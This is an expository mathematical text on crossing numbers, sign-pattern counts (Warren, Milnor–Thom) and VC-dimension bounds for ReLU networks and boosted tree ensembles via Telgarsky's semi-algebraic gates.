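# Crossing-number and sign-pattern bounds for neural networks and boosted trees

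## Classifiers, growth functions and VC dimension

Statistical learning theory uses crossing numbers and sign patterns to measure how complicated a classifier can be. A binary classifier assigns each input one of two labels, 0 or 1. Many classifiers, including neural networks and boosted decision trees, compute a real number f(x) from the input x and compare it with a threshold. With the threshold at 1/2, the classifier is 1[f(x) ≥ 1/2], where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The value 1/2 is a convention, since adding a constant to f can shift the threshold to any other value, and much of the literature uses 0.

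If f consists of polynomials and comparisons, we can explicitly bound how many times its label changes as the input moves along a line. We can also bound the number of ways a family of such functions can label a given set of data. The second bound matters for learning because it limits how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.

### Training error and true error

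A learning algorithm receives m labelled examples and picks a classifier h from some class H. The training error of h is the fraction of those examples that h gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that h gets a new example wrong. Only the training error is observable. The results below assume that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one distribution, so they do not apply if the new data come from a different one.

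If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a good estimate of its true error. The training error is an average of m independent zeros and ones, and by Hoeffding's inequality, such an average differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For m = 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3 percent.

Learning breaks the condition because the algorithm picks h for how well it does on the sample. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Suppose there are 2n students, the class contains every mapping from IDs to "even" or "odd", and the sample has n students. Some mapping fits the sample perfectly. But at least half of the students are outside the sample,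 and on them the mapping can do no better than a coin toss, so its expected true error is at least 1/4 even though its training error is zero.

If a finite class H has N members, the probability that any of them has a gap of ε or more between training error and true error is at most 2Ne^(−2mε²), which is N times the bound for a single member. Solving for ε shows that the bound on the gap grows only with the square root of ln N. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets this as a version of Occam's razor, because ln N measures the length of the description needed to specify one member of the class, and a short description that fits many examples is unlikely to do so by luck. This bound is useless for networks with real-valued weights, because they form an infinite class.

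### Counting labellings

Two classifiers that agree on all m training points have the same training error, so the data give no reason to prefer one to the other. The relevant measure of a class's size is therefore the number of distinct labellings it can produce on those points, which is finite even when the class is infinite.

The growth function Π(m) of a class H is the largest number of distinct labellings that H can give to a set of m points. It is at most 2^m. H *shatters* a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set. The VC dimension of H, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

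Proving a lower bound on the VC dimension takes only one set of points that the classifiers shatter. An upper bound is usually harder, because it requires showing that they shatter no set of the next size. For example, classifiers that assign 1 inside some interval of the real line and 0 outside shatter any two points, but they can't produce 1, 0, 1 on three points, so their VC dimension is 2. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives several more examples. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4, because among any five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the rest. Half-spaces in k dimensions (everything on one side of a hyperplane) have VC dimension k + 1. Convex polygons with k corners have VC dimension 2k + 1, and convex polygons with no limit on corners have infinite VC dimension.

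The VC dimension equals the number of parameters for intervals (two) and rectangles (four), but this does not hold in general. Zhao points out that the classifiers that take the sign of sin(ax) have a single parameter a and infinite VC dimension, because a large a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labelling of suitably placed points. Bounds that depend on the number of parameters therefore need some restriction on how the parameters enter the function, such as requiring it to be a polynomial of bounded degree in them.

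The Sauer–Shelah lemma connects the VC dimension to the growth function. If H has VC dimension V, then

Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,V),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m ≥ V ≥ 1 the right-hand side is at most (em/V)^V. So a growth function equals 2^m up to m = V, and from then on a polynomial of degree V bounds it. Nothing in between is possible: no class has a growth function like 2^√m. For V = 10 and m = 1,000 the lemma allows about 10^24 labellings, against roughly 10^301 conceivable ones.

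The proof is by induction on the number of points. Let B(m,V) be the largest number of labellings of m points that shatter no V + 1 of them. Take a largest such collection and erase the label of the last point from each labelling. The distinct shortened labellings still shatter no V + 1 points, so there are at most B(m−1,V) of them. Some shortened labellings come from two originals, one with a 0 at the last point and one with a 1. If these "double" labellings shatter a set, the originals shatter that set with the last point added. The doubles therefore shatter at most V − 1 points and number at most B(m−1,V−1). Hence B(m,V) ≤ B(m−1,V) + B(m−1,V−1). This is the recursion of Pascal's triangle, and it yields the sum of binomial coefficients above.

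### Why a small count makes training error informative

The growth function leads to a guarantee that covers every classifier in the class at once, which is why the name for such results is *uniform convergence*. In the version that Mohri gives, let H have VC dimension V and let m ≥ V. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m examples, every h in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √(2V ln(em/V) / m) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)).

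Since the inequality holds for all of H simultaneously, it holds for whichever h the algorithm picks, however it picks.

The first square root comes from the number of labellings. The proof replaces the true error by the error on a second, imaginary sample of m examples. Both samples come from the same distribution, so we can toss a coin for each i and swap the i-th examples of the two samples on heads without changing any expected value. The problem is then to bound how closely the labellings that H can produce match m coin tosses. A fixed labelling has a correlation of order 1/√m with the tosses. The best of Π(m) labellings reaches at most √(2 ln Π(m) / m) on average, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma turns this into the term in the bound. The last square root accounts for the chance that the sample was unusual.

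Each labelling that a class can produce is one more chance to fit the data by accident, and the probability of any single large accident shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. If the number of labellings grows only polynomially, the overall probability of a large accident still shrinks toward zero, so a low training error is evidence of a low true error. If the class can produce all 2^m labellings, their number grows as fast as the probability of each accident shrinks. The term √(2 ln Π(m) / m) is then about 1.18 for every m, so it places no limit on an error rate, which cannot exceed 1.

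For V = 10 and δ = 0.05, the two square roots add up to about 0.14 at 10,000 examples and 0.017 at a million. The first root alone stays above 1/2 until m is about 37 times V, so with fewer examples the bound is vacuous, meaning no better than guessing, even if the training error is zero. A guarantee that holds under every distribution requires some limit on V. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* proves that for a class of infinite VC dimension, at any sample size, there are distributions on which the expected largest gap between true and training error is at least 1/4.

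### Networks, trees and ensembles

A feedforward neural network is an acyclic graph of simple computing units. As defined in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017), every edge has a weight and every unit has a bias. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its edge, adds up the results and the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation. The output unit applies no activation. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max{0, z}. The size of a network is described by the number of parameters W (weights and biases together), the number of non-linear units U, and the number of layers L, which is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

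For example, a network with two ReLU units and an output unit can compute |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x), so U = 2 and L = 2. Each ReLU unit has one weight and one bias, and the output unit has two weights and one bias, so W = 7. With a threshold of 1/2, this network assigns label 0 to inputs strictly between −1/2 and 1/2 and label 1 to all others. Keeping the graph fixed and letting the seven parameters take all real values gives a class of classifiers, and the growth function and VC dimension are properties of this class.

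A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, called splits, to the input. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, uses trees in which each split tests whether a weighted sum of the input's coordinates reaches some threshold. The most familiar trees use only one coordinate per split. The result of each test sends the input left or right, to another split or to a leaf. Each leaf holds a constant, which the tree outputs for every input that reaches that leaf. A tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves.

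A boosted tree ensemble is a weighted sum of T such trees, c₁g₁(x) + … + c_T g_T(x), which a threshold turns into a classifier. Boosting algorithms usually build the trees one after another, each new tree concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones handle badly. The counts below do not depend on that procedure. They cover every ensemble with T trees of s splits, including those that no boosting algorithm would ever find. (Margin bounds, which look at how lopsided the vote of the ensemble is, use more information about the particular ensemble.)

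### Two counts

A network or an ensemble is a function F(w, x) of the parameters w and the input x. We can fix either one and vary the other.

Fixing w gives a single function f. As x moves along a straight line, the label 1[f ≥ 1/2] divides the line into intervals on which it is constant. The crossing number Cr(f) is the number of these intervals. It is unrelated to the crossing number of a graph, which counts how often edges cross in a drawing, and to the "spanning trees of low crossing number" of computational geometry, where the term refers to how many edges of a tree a line can cut.

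We can instead fix the inputs x₁, …, x_m and vary the parameters w. Each w produces one labelling of the m points. The growth function is the largest number of different labellings that can be produced this way, over all choices of m points.

For fixed a and b with a ≠ 0, the classifier 1[ax + b ≥ 0] on the real line changes label exactly once, at x = −b/a, so its crossing number is 2. If a = 0, the label never changes and the crossing number is 1. In the convention with threshold 1/2, this classifier corresponds to f(x) = ax + b + 1/2.

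Fix m distinct points and let (a, b) range over the plane. For each point x_i, the equation ax_i + b = 0 describes a line through the origin of the (a, b)-plane. On one side of the line x_i gets label 1, and on the other side it gets label 0. The m lines cut the plane into 2m sectors. Each sector gives a different labelling, and parameters on the lines add no new ones, so Π(m) = 2m. For three points in increasing order, the six labellings are 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The labellings 010 and 101 are missing because the label would have to change twice. Two points have all four labellings, but three points never have all eight, so the VC dimension is 2. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives an upper bound of seven labellings for three points, compared with the actual six.

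The two counts are related here because the inputs lie on a line. If every function in a class on the real line has crossing number at most c, none of them can give alternating labels to c + 1 points, so the VC dimension is at most c. This bound fails in higher dimensions. A straight line crosses the boundary of a half-space at most once, so half-spaces have crossing number at most 2 along every line, but their VC dimension in k dimensions is k + 1. A large crossing number also doesn't imply a large growth function. The function sin(1000x) has infinitely many crossings, but a class containing only that function produces exactly one labelling of any data set, so its VC dimension is 0. The crossing number describes how intricate a single function is, which makes it the right quantity for asking whether a simpler function could imitate it, while learning from data depends on the growth function,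 which counts the labellings a whole class can produce.

Still, the same method bounds both. It goes through the computation unit by unit and counts the pieces into which the space of the moving variable has been cut, where each unit's output is a fixed polynomial on each piece. If the moving variable is a position on a line, counting the roots of polynomials in one variable is enough, but if it is a vector of W parameters, the method needs a bound on the number of sign patterns of polynomials in many variables.

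Such a bound goes back to *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds* (Warren, 1968), which studied how well polynomials can approximate continuous functions. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) derived polynomial bounds on the VC dimension of classes with real parameters, including neural networks. Telgarsky then used one definition, the semi-algebraic gate, to cover both networks and boosted trees, and used crossing numbers to compare what the two can represent.

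## How many sign patterns a set of polynomials can have

A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so m nonzero polynomials of degree at most d have at most md roots in total. These roots cut the line into at most md + 1 open intervals. No polynomial changes sign inside an interval, so the polynomials have at most md + 1 sign patterns away from the roots. For 20 polynomials of degree 3, the bound is 61, although 20 signs can form about a million combinations.

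In two variables, the simplest case is a set of lines. A polynomial of degree 1 in the plane is zero on a line, positive on one side and negative on the other. If we draw the lines one at a time, the m-th line meets the earlier ones in at most m − 1 points. These points divide the new line into at most m pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. So m lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + m) = 1 + m + C(m,2) regions. Ten lines make at most 56 regions, so ten polynomials of degree 1 in two variables have at most 56 sign patterns at points where none of them is zero.

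Warren's bound covers every degree and every number of variables. If we distinguish only two signs, "positive" and "not positive", then m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, with n ≤ m, have at most

2(2emd/n)^n

sign patterns. For ten lines this is 2(10e)², or about 1,478. That is 26 times the true maximum, and it even exceeds 1,024, the number of ways to choose ten signs. For lines, the bound only becomes informative at m = 11. At 100 lines it is about 148,000, while the true maximum is 5,051 and the number of conceivable patterns is about 10^30.

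The formula has the right exponent. For lines, both the bound and the true maximum grow like m², and their ratio never exceeds 4e², or about 30. The formula's constants are loose, but they matter much less than the exponent for the VC dimension. Shattering m points takes 2^m labellings, so the relevant quantity is the logarithm of the count, which is roughly n log(md/n). The exponent n multiplies the logarithm, while a constant factor in the base only adds a constant to log(md/n).

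### Components of a real algebraic set

Warren's proof relies on an older result about the shape of the zero set of polynomials. A real algebraic set is the set of points in n-dimensional space at which some given polynomials are all zero. Its connected components are the separate pieces that it consists of. If the polynomials have degree at most d, the set has at most

d(2d − 1)^(n−1)

components, however many polynomials there are. For n = 1 this is d, the familiar bound on the number of roots. Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Betti Numbers of Semialgebraic Sets Defined by Quantifier-Free Formulae*, credit the result to Petrovskii, Oleinik, Milnor and Thom, and it is often called the Milnor–Thom bound. It actually limits the sum of the Betti numbers, which count holes of various dimensions as well as components, but sign patterns only require the components.

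Oleinik and Petrovskii worked around 1950 on smooth hypersurfaces, which are sets defined by a single equation. Milnor (1964), in *On the Betti numbers of real varieties*, and Thom a year later dropped the smoothness assumption. *Betti Number Bounds, Applications and Algorithms* (Basu, Pollack and Roy, 2005) describes the common method, which is to count the critical points of a projection.

The equations f₁ = 0, …, f_r = 0 hold together exactly when F = f₁² + … + f_r² is zero. This replaces them with one equation of degree 2d, so the bound depends on 2d and not on the number of equations. The zero set of F may not be smooth, so we enclose it in a thin tube. We choose R large enough that the ball of radius R meets every component, and define the tube as the set of points where F ≤ ε(R² − |x|²). For small ε, different components of the zero set lie in different components of the tube. The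 tube's surface is given by an equation of degree 2d and is smooth for almost every ε.

For any direction we call "up", each component of the tube has a highest and a lowest point, both on its surface. At these points, the derivatives of the surface's equation in the n − 1 horizontal directions are zero, so these points solve a system of n equations, one of degree 2d and n − 1 of degree 2d − 1. For a typical choice of "up", the solutions are non-degenerate, and Bezout's theorem limits their number to the product of the degrees, 2d(2d − 1)^(n−1). Each component contains at least two solutions, so there are at most d(2d − 1)^(n−1) components.

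The simpler approach of applying Bezout's theorem to the original equations fails because a system can have more isolated real solutions than the product of its degrees. Barone and Basu (2013), in *On a Real Analogue of Bezout Inequality*, give a well-known counterexample in three-dimensional space. Two of the equations are both x₃ = 0. The third is (x₁ − 1)²(x₁ − 2)²…(x₁ − d)² + (x₂ − 1)²(x₂ − 2)²…(x₂ − d)² = 0. The degrees are 1, 1 and 2d, with product 2d, but the system has d² real solutions, which form a square grid. Over the complex numbers these points lie on curves of solutions, so Bezout's theorem does not count them as isolated.

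Grids also show that the Milnor–Thom bound has the right exponent. The n equations (x_i − 1)(x_i − 2)…(x_i − d) = 0 have degree d, and their common zeros are d^n separate points. The bound is at most 2^(n−1) times this number.

### Warren's proof

Let p₁, …, p_m be the polynomials, and suppose that K different two-valued sign patterns occur, where zero and negative count as the same sign. For each pattern, choose one point at which it occurs. To remove any zeros at these points, subtract from each polynomial a positive constant smaller than any positive value it takes at a chosen point. Positive values stay positive and all other values are now negative, so every chosen point keeps its pattern.

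By Sard's theorem, the new zero sets are also in general position for almost every choice of the constants. Each zero set is then a smooth hypersurface (or empty), any l of them meet in a smooth set of dimension n − l, and no n + 1 of them share a point. For example, three lines through one point become three lines that form a small triangle.

The complement of the zero sets is the space with all of those sets removed. If two chosen points have different patterns, any path between them passes through a zero of some polynomial. The points therefore lie in different components of the complement, so K is at most the number of components.

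We can count the components by removing the zero sets one at a time, as with the lines. Removing a smooth hypersurface with c components from a connected region leaves at most c + 1 pieces, because each component has only two sides. So the m-th zero set adds at most one component for each piece into which the earlier zero sets cut it. Counting those pieces is the same problem with m − 1 polynomials on a surface of one dimension less. This is the same kind of recursion as in the proof of the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Unrolling it bounds the number of components by a sum over all sets of at most n polynomials, where each set contributes the number of components of its common zeros. The empty set contributes 1, for the whole space.

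There are C(m,l) sets of l polynomials, and the Milnor–Thom bound applies to the common zeros of each. So K is at most

1 + d(2d − 1)^(n−1) · [C(m,1) + C(m,2) + … + C(m,n)].

For ten lines this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so the bound is still exact at this point. Two simplifications then loosen it. Replacing d(2d − 1)^(n−1) by 2(2d)^n raises that factor from 1 to 8 for lines. Replacing the sum of binomial coefficients by (em/n)^n, which requires n ≤ m, raises 56 to about 184.7. Together they give 8 × 184.7 ≈ 1,478, the figure from above.

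### Two signs or three

Warren's theorem appears with several constants, partly because authors count different things. In Warren's original version, a pattern only counts if none of the polynomials is zero. Alon, Defant and colleagues (2023) quote this version in *Ordering Candidates via Vantage Points* as 2(2d)^n times the sum of 2^l·C(m,l) for l from 0 to n. Many authors use the simpler form (4emd/n)^n. Bartlett and colleagues use the bound 2(2emd/n)^n for neural networks and describe it as a slight improvement on Warren. This bound allows the polynomials to be zero but counts zero as negative. It also holds if zero counts as positive, as in the label 1[f ≥ 1/2], since we can replace every p by −p.

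If zero counts as a third sign, two polynomials, p − ε and p + ε, take the place of each p. Subtracting a constant alone would turn zeros into negative numbers and merge patterns that should stay distinct. At a chosen point, both new polynomials are positive if p is positive, and both are negative if p is negative. If p is zero, p − ε is negative and p + ε is positive. The two-valued pattern of the 2m new polynomials therefore determines the three-valued pattern of the old ones. Warren's bound for 2m polynomials is 2(4emd/n)^n, which is at most (8emd/n)^n. *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020) describes the same doubling as the step from Warren's (4emd/n)^n to the three-sign bound.

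| What counts as a sign | Upper bound | Bound for ten lines | True maximum for ten lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative, no zeros allowed | (4emd/n)^n | 2,956 | 56 |
| Positive or not positive | 2(2emd/n)^n | 1,478 | 56 |
| Positive, zero or negative | (8emd/n)^n | 11,822 | 201 |

The 201 patterns in the last row correspond to the 56 regions, 100 segments and 45 crossing points formed by ten lines. Two signs are enough for classifiers that only test inequalities, but a test of the form "p = 0" requires three.

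### Sharper counts

A single sign pattern can occur in several separate places. For example, x² − 1 is positive on two intervals. Warren's argument counts the components of the complement, so it counts these places separately when no polynomial is zero. For patterns with zeros, the doubling argument counts only the patterns themselves. Pollack and Roy bounded the number of components for these patterns too in 1993. *Refined Bounds on the Number of Connected Components of Sign Conditions* (Barone and Basu, 2011) reports that the components of all three-valued sign patterns together number at most C(m,n)·O(d)^n, where O(d)^n means a constant multiple of d, raised to the power n. The number of patterns is enough for shattering, but geometers need the component count for questions such as whether one arrangement of points can be moved into another without changing the orientation of any triple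 on the way.

Basu, Pollack and Roy made the constant explicit in *On the Betti Numbers of Sign Conditions*. Their bound is the sum of C(m,l)·4^l·d(2d − 1)^(n−1) over l from 0 to n. For ten lines this gives 761, much closer to 201 than the 11,822 in the table. The powers of 4 arise because the proof replaces each polynomial with four slightly shifted copies.

The same three mathematicians later found a proof that avoids the copies. Basu, Pollack and Roy, in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Semi-algebraically Connected Components*, show that for fixed n and d the number of components is at most

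(2d)^n m^n / n! + O(m^(n−1)),

or (2d)^k s^k / k! + O(s^(k−1)) in their notation, with s polynomials in k variables. The best earlier leading term was ½(8d)^n m^n / n!. No smaller leading term is possible. If each polynomial is a product of d linear ones in general position, the zero sets consist of md hyperplanes, and these produce (2d)^n m^n / n! components to leading order. For ten lines the leading term is 200, one less than the true value.

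Basu and colleagues prove this by working over the complex numbers, where Bezout-type theorems are available, and then transferring the result back to the reals. They point out that shifting the polynomials into general position, as in Warren's proof, works for hyperplanes, but for higher degrees a small shift can reduce the number of components. For example, x² + y² is zero at a single point, and adding any positive constant removes that component. This does not affect Warren's proof, which only tracks chosen points and their two-valued signs.

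This refinement doesn't help much in bounding VC dimensions. The refined bound is tight as m grows with n and d fixed, but its lower-order terms contain factors as large as d^O(n²). In learning, n is the number of parameters, which may be in the millions, and the relevant m is often only moderately larger than n. Warren's bound is cruder, but it holds for every m ≥ n and has no hidden constants.

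The bound can also be refined when the variables must satisfy equations of their own. If these equations have degree at most d₀, with 2d₀ ≤ d, and define a set of dimension n′, the bound of Barone and Basu (2011) is (md)^(n′) · d₀^(n−n′) · O(1)^n, so the exponent of m is the dimension of that set. If the equations are linear, we can use them to eliminate variables and count those that remain. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, does this for networks whose P weights are fixed affine functions of M adjustable numbers. At most min{M, P} variables remain, and the resulting count of sign patterns limits how well such networks can approximate functions.

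Warren's method also works for some functions that are not polynomials. Alon and colleagues extend it to sums of roots of polynomials, such as sums of distances. They multiply each sum by all its conjugates, as one does to remove a square root from a denominator. The product is a polynomial that is zero wherever the original sum is zero, so its zero set divides the space at least as finely. The product's degree grows exponentially with the number of roots. They use this method to count the ways N candidates in D-dimensional space can be ranked by their total distance to k movable points. For fixed k and fixed D ≥ 2, the maximum is of order N^(2Dk), far below the N! conceivable rankings. Khovanskii proved an analogue of Warren's theorem for functions that involve exponentials, and *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) uses it alongside the polynomial version.

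### From sign patterns to VC dimension

Goldberg and Jerrum turned the count into a general theorem about classifiers. Consider a class with k real parameters w = (w₁, …, w_k). Suppose that a Boolean formula decides the label of an input x, and that the formula combines s tests of the form p(x, w) > 0, p(x, w) ≥ 0 or p(x, w) = 0, where each p is a polynomial of degree at most d. Then the VC dimension of the class is at most

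2k log₂(8eds).

To prove this, fix m inputs. Each test at each input becomes a polynomial in w alone, which makes ms polynomials of degree at most d in k variables. Their signs decide the outcome of every test and hence all m labels. So the class produces no more labellings than these polynomials have three-valued sign patterns. If ms ≥ k, that is at most (8emds/k)^k. If the class shatters the m inputs, then 2^m ≤ (8emds/k)^k. Taking logarithms and writing r = m/k and a = 8eds, we get

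r ≤ log₂ a + log₂ r.

If r ≤ a, the right-hand side is at most 2 log₂ a, which gives the theorem's bound. If r > a, the right-hand side is less than 2 log₂ r. But a is at least 8e (about 21.7), and r > 2 log₂ r for every r above 4, so r cannot exceed a. In the remaining case, ms < k, there are fewer than k inputs and the theorem holds trivially.

The proof uses the formula only to turn signs into labels, so the formula's length and structure don't matter beyond the number of distinct polynomials in it. Since the inputs are fixed, we can take d to be the degree in the parameters and ignore the degree in x. If all tests are inequalities, the same steps with the two-sign bound give 2k log₂(4eds).

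Vidyasagar and Rojas, in *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks with Polynomial Activation Functions*, also arrive at 2k log₂(4eds), starting directly from the Milnor–Thom bound. They then sharpen it for polynomials that lack many of the possible terms. For an example network with 70 parameters, they report a bound about 12.5 percent lower, but their calculation has two entries of a vector in the wrong order. With the order their definition requires, the bound is about 0.1 percent lower.

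Since s appears inside a logarithm, even an exponential number of tests can be acceptable. *Improved Generalization Bound and Learning of Sparsity Patterns for Data-Driven Low-Rank Approximation* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) applies the theorem to programs that do arithmetic on their parameters and branch on the results, so s is the number of distinct expressions on which the program can branch. The paper studies a learned matrix with q rows that compresses data before a further computation. An earlier analysis by Bartlett, Indyk and Wagner had a factor of 2^q in the number of tests, which contributed a term proportional to q for every adjustable entry of the matrix. Sakaue and Oki do the same computation with a factor of q instead, which reduces the contribution to log q.

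### Discs and conics

For geometric classes, the theorem's bound can be far above the true VC dimension. The disc with centre (a, b) and radius r contains the point (x, y) if (x − a)² + (y − b)² − r² ≤ 0. This is one test of degree 2 with three parameters, so the theorem bounds the VC dimension of discs by 6 log₂(16e), or about 32.7. Since the VC dimension is an integer, it is at most 32.

The true VC dimension of discs is 3. It is at least 3 because discs can pick out every subset of the corners of an equilateral triangle. A point (x, y) lies in the disc with centre (a, b) and radius r when x² + y² − 2ax − 2by + c ≤ 0, where c = a² + b² − r². For a fixed point, the left-hand side has degree 1 in (a, b, c), so four points correspond to four planes in a three-dimensional parameter space. By the sum from Warren's proof, there are at most 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15 sign patterns, so discs cannot produce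 all 16 labellings needed to shatter four points.

Conics are a similar example. The regions of the plane where Ax² + Bxy + Cy² + Dx + Ey + F > 0 include the insides and outsides of ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. There are six parameters, and the test has degree 1 in them, so the theorem gives an upper bound of 12 log₂(8e), or about 53.3, on the VC dimension. But seven points correspond to seven hyperplanes in six dimensions, which allow at most 127 of the 128 labellings, so the VC dimension is at most 6. It is exactly 6, because for six points that do not lie on a common conic we can solve for coefficients that produce any six values.

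The table shows where the excess arises. Each column gives the largest m that the respective bound fails to rule out.

| Class | k | d | 2k log₂(8eds) | Warren's two-sign bound, solved for m | Sum of components, solved for m | True VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs, by centre and radius | 3 | 2 | 32 | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| Discs, by a, b and c | 3 | 1 | 26 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Conic regions | 6 | 1 | 53 | 29 | 6 | 6 |

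The two rows for discs describe the same sets and differ only in the choice of parameters. The VC dimension does not depend on that choice, but all three bounds do. In these examples, when the tests have degree 1 in the parameters, the sum of components gives the exact answer, and any excess over it comes from the simplifications that shorten the formula.

For polynomials of high degree, the theorem's bound is much closer to tight, and the logarithm of the degree is unavoidable. Suppose there is one parameter w and the inputs are numbered 1 to m. For each i, there is a polynomial q_i(w) that, for every j from 0 to 2^m − 1, is positive on the interval between j and j + 1 if the i-th binary digit of j is 1, and negative if it is 0. The digit changes at most 2^m − 1 times as j increases, so degree d = 2^m − 1 is enough. If input i gets label 1 when q_i(w) > 0, moving w through the intervals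 produces all 2^m labellings, so one parameter shatters log₂(d + 1) inputs. With k parameters, each determining the labels of its own group of inputs, the class shatters k log₂(d + 1) inputs. For large d, the upper bound of 2k log₂(8ed) is only about twice that.

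## Semi-algebraic gates

A ReLU unit, a maximum and a decision tree each compare some polynomials with zero, and the results determine which polynomial gives the output. Telgarsky's definition of a semi-algebraic gate covers all three.

A function f of the real variables v = (v₁, …, v_k) is a (t, α, β)-semi-algebraic gate if there are t polynomials q₁, …, q_t of degree at most α and finitely many polynomials p₁, …, p_J of degree at most β such that

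f(v) = Σ_j p_j(v) · Π_{i ∈ A_j} 1[q_i(v) ≥ 0] · Π_{i ∈ B_j} 1[q_i(v) < 0].

Here j runs from 1 to J, and A_j and B_j are subsets of {1, …, t}. The polynomials q_i are the tests. For the j-th term, A_j lists the tests that must be at least zero, and B_j lists those that must be below zero. The product of the brackets is 1 if v meets all these conditions and 0 otherwise, so p_j contributes to f only in the region where they hold. If both sets are empty, p_j contributes everywhere, so an ordinary polynomial of degree β is a gate with t = 0. The regions may overlap, and f(v) is the sum of p_j(v) over all terms whose conditions v meets, or zero if there are none.

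### Four examples

A ReLU unit with weights a and bias b computes

σ(a·v + b) = (a·v + b) · 1[a·v + b ≥ 0].

The gate has one test, q₁ = a·v + b, and its output polynomial is the same expression. Both have degree 1, so it is a (1, 1, 1) gate. It has two pieces but needs only one term, because one piece is zero.

The maximum of three numbers needs the tests q₁ = v₁ − v₂, q₂ = v₁ − v₃ and q₃ = v₂ − v₃:

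max(v₁, v₂, v₃) = v₁ · 1[q₁ ≥ 0] · 1[q₂ ≥ 0] + v₂ · 1[q₁ < 0] · 1[q₃ ≥ 0] + v₃ · 1[q₂ < 0] · 1[q₃ < 0].

The formula mixes "≥" and "<" so that it counts the maximum only once when there are ties. If v₁ = v₂ = v₃, for example, only the first term is on. The maximum of three numbers is a (3, 1, 1) gate. For the maximum of r numbers, Telgarsky counts r(r − 1) tests, which would be six here, but r(r − 1)/2 are enough because vᵢ − vⱼ and vⱼ − vᵢ can share one test.

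In a tree with two splits, suppose that inputs with q₁(x) < 0 go straight to a leaf with value r₁. All others go on to a second split, which sends them to a leaf with value r₂ if q₂(x) < 0 and to one with value r₃ otherwise. The tree computes

g₁(x) = r₁ · 1[q₁ < 0] + r₂ · 1[q₁ ≥ 0] · 1[q₂ < 0] + r₃ · 1[q₁ ≥ 0] · 1[q₂ ≥ 0].

The tests have degree 1 and the outputs are constants, so this is a (2, 1, 0) gate. More generally, a tree with s splits is an (s, 1, 0) gate. Telgarsky instead sets t to the tree's total number of nodes, including leaves. This roughly doubles t, since a tree with two splits has five nodes.

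Let g₂ be a second tree of the same shape, with tests q₃ and q₄ and leaf values r₄, r₅ and r₆. The ensemble c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ is

c₁r₁ · 1[q₁ < 0] + c₁r₂ · 1[q₁ ≥ 0] · 1[q₂ < 0] + c₁r₃ · 1[q₁ ≥ 0] · 1[q₂ ≥ 0]
+ c₂r₄ · 1[q₃ < 0] + c₂r₅ · 1[q₃ ≥ 0] · 1[q₄ < 0] + c₂r₆ · 1[q₃ ≥ 0] · 1[q₄ ≥ 0].

This is a (4, 1, 0) gate with six terms. At any x, two of the terms are on, one from each tree. An ensemble of T trees with s splits each is a (Ts, 1, 0) gate.

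### Why the number of terms does not matter

The number of terms J is not part of the gate's description (t, α, β). We could also write the ensemble above with nine terms, one for each pair of leaves from the two trees, without changing the function or its four tests. For 100 trees with two splits each, one term per leaf gives 300 terms, while one term per combination of leaves, taking one from each tree, gives 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47.

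An example with a single number x shows why this makes no difference. Suppose the first tree splits at 1 and 3 and has leaf values 0, 2 and 1 from left to right, and the second splits at 2 and 4 and has leaf values 1, 0 and 3. With both weights equal to 1, the sum is 1 for x < 1, 3 for 1 ≤ x < 2, 2 for 2 ≤ x < 3, 1 for 3 ≤ x < 4, and 4 for x ≥ 4. The four thresholds cut the line into five intervals, so only five of the nine pairs of leaves occur together. Intersecting intervals creates no new boundaries, because an intersection can only begin where one of the intervals begins and end where one of them ends. The 100 trees have 200 thresholds, so their sum has at most 201 pieces along a line.

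In higher dimensions, the tests divide the space into cells, each consisting of all points with the same signs. Within a cell, every bracket in the formula is constant, so f equals a single polynomial of degree at most β. Warren's bound limits the number of cells, which is the number of sign patterns of the t tests. Adding terms changes which polynomial applies in a cell but does not add cells.

The count here must include only the cells, not every region that the tests can define. A lemma in Telgarsky's paper claims a bound on the number of all nonempty intersections, which is false as stated. For example, 100 thresholds on the line define 200 half-lines and 4,950 bounded intervals, but the lemma's bound is about 2,175. Telgarsky's bound on the VC dimension still holds because its proof only requires counting the cells, and this example has 101 of them.

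### Degree in the inputs and degree in the weights

ReLU is a (1, 1, 1) gate when the weights are fixed numbers. In the sum a₁v₁ + … + a_kv_k + b, the product a₁v₁ has degree 1 if only v₁ varies, but degree 2 if a₁ varies as well. If weights and inputs both count as variables, a ReLU unit is a (1, 2, 2) gate.

For crossing numbers, the weights are fixed and the input moves along a line, so the first description applies. Composing functions of degree 1 gives a function of degree 1, so a ReLU network of any depth is piecewise linear along the line.

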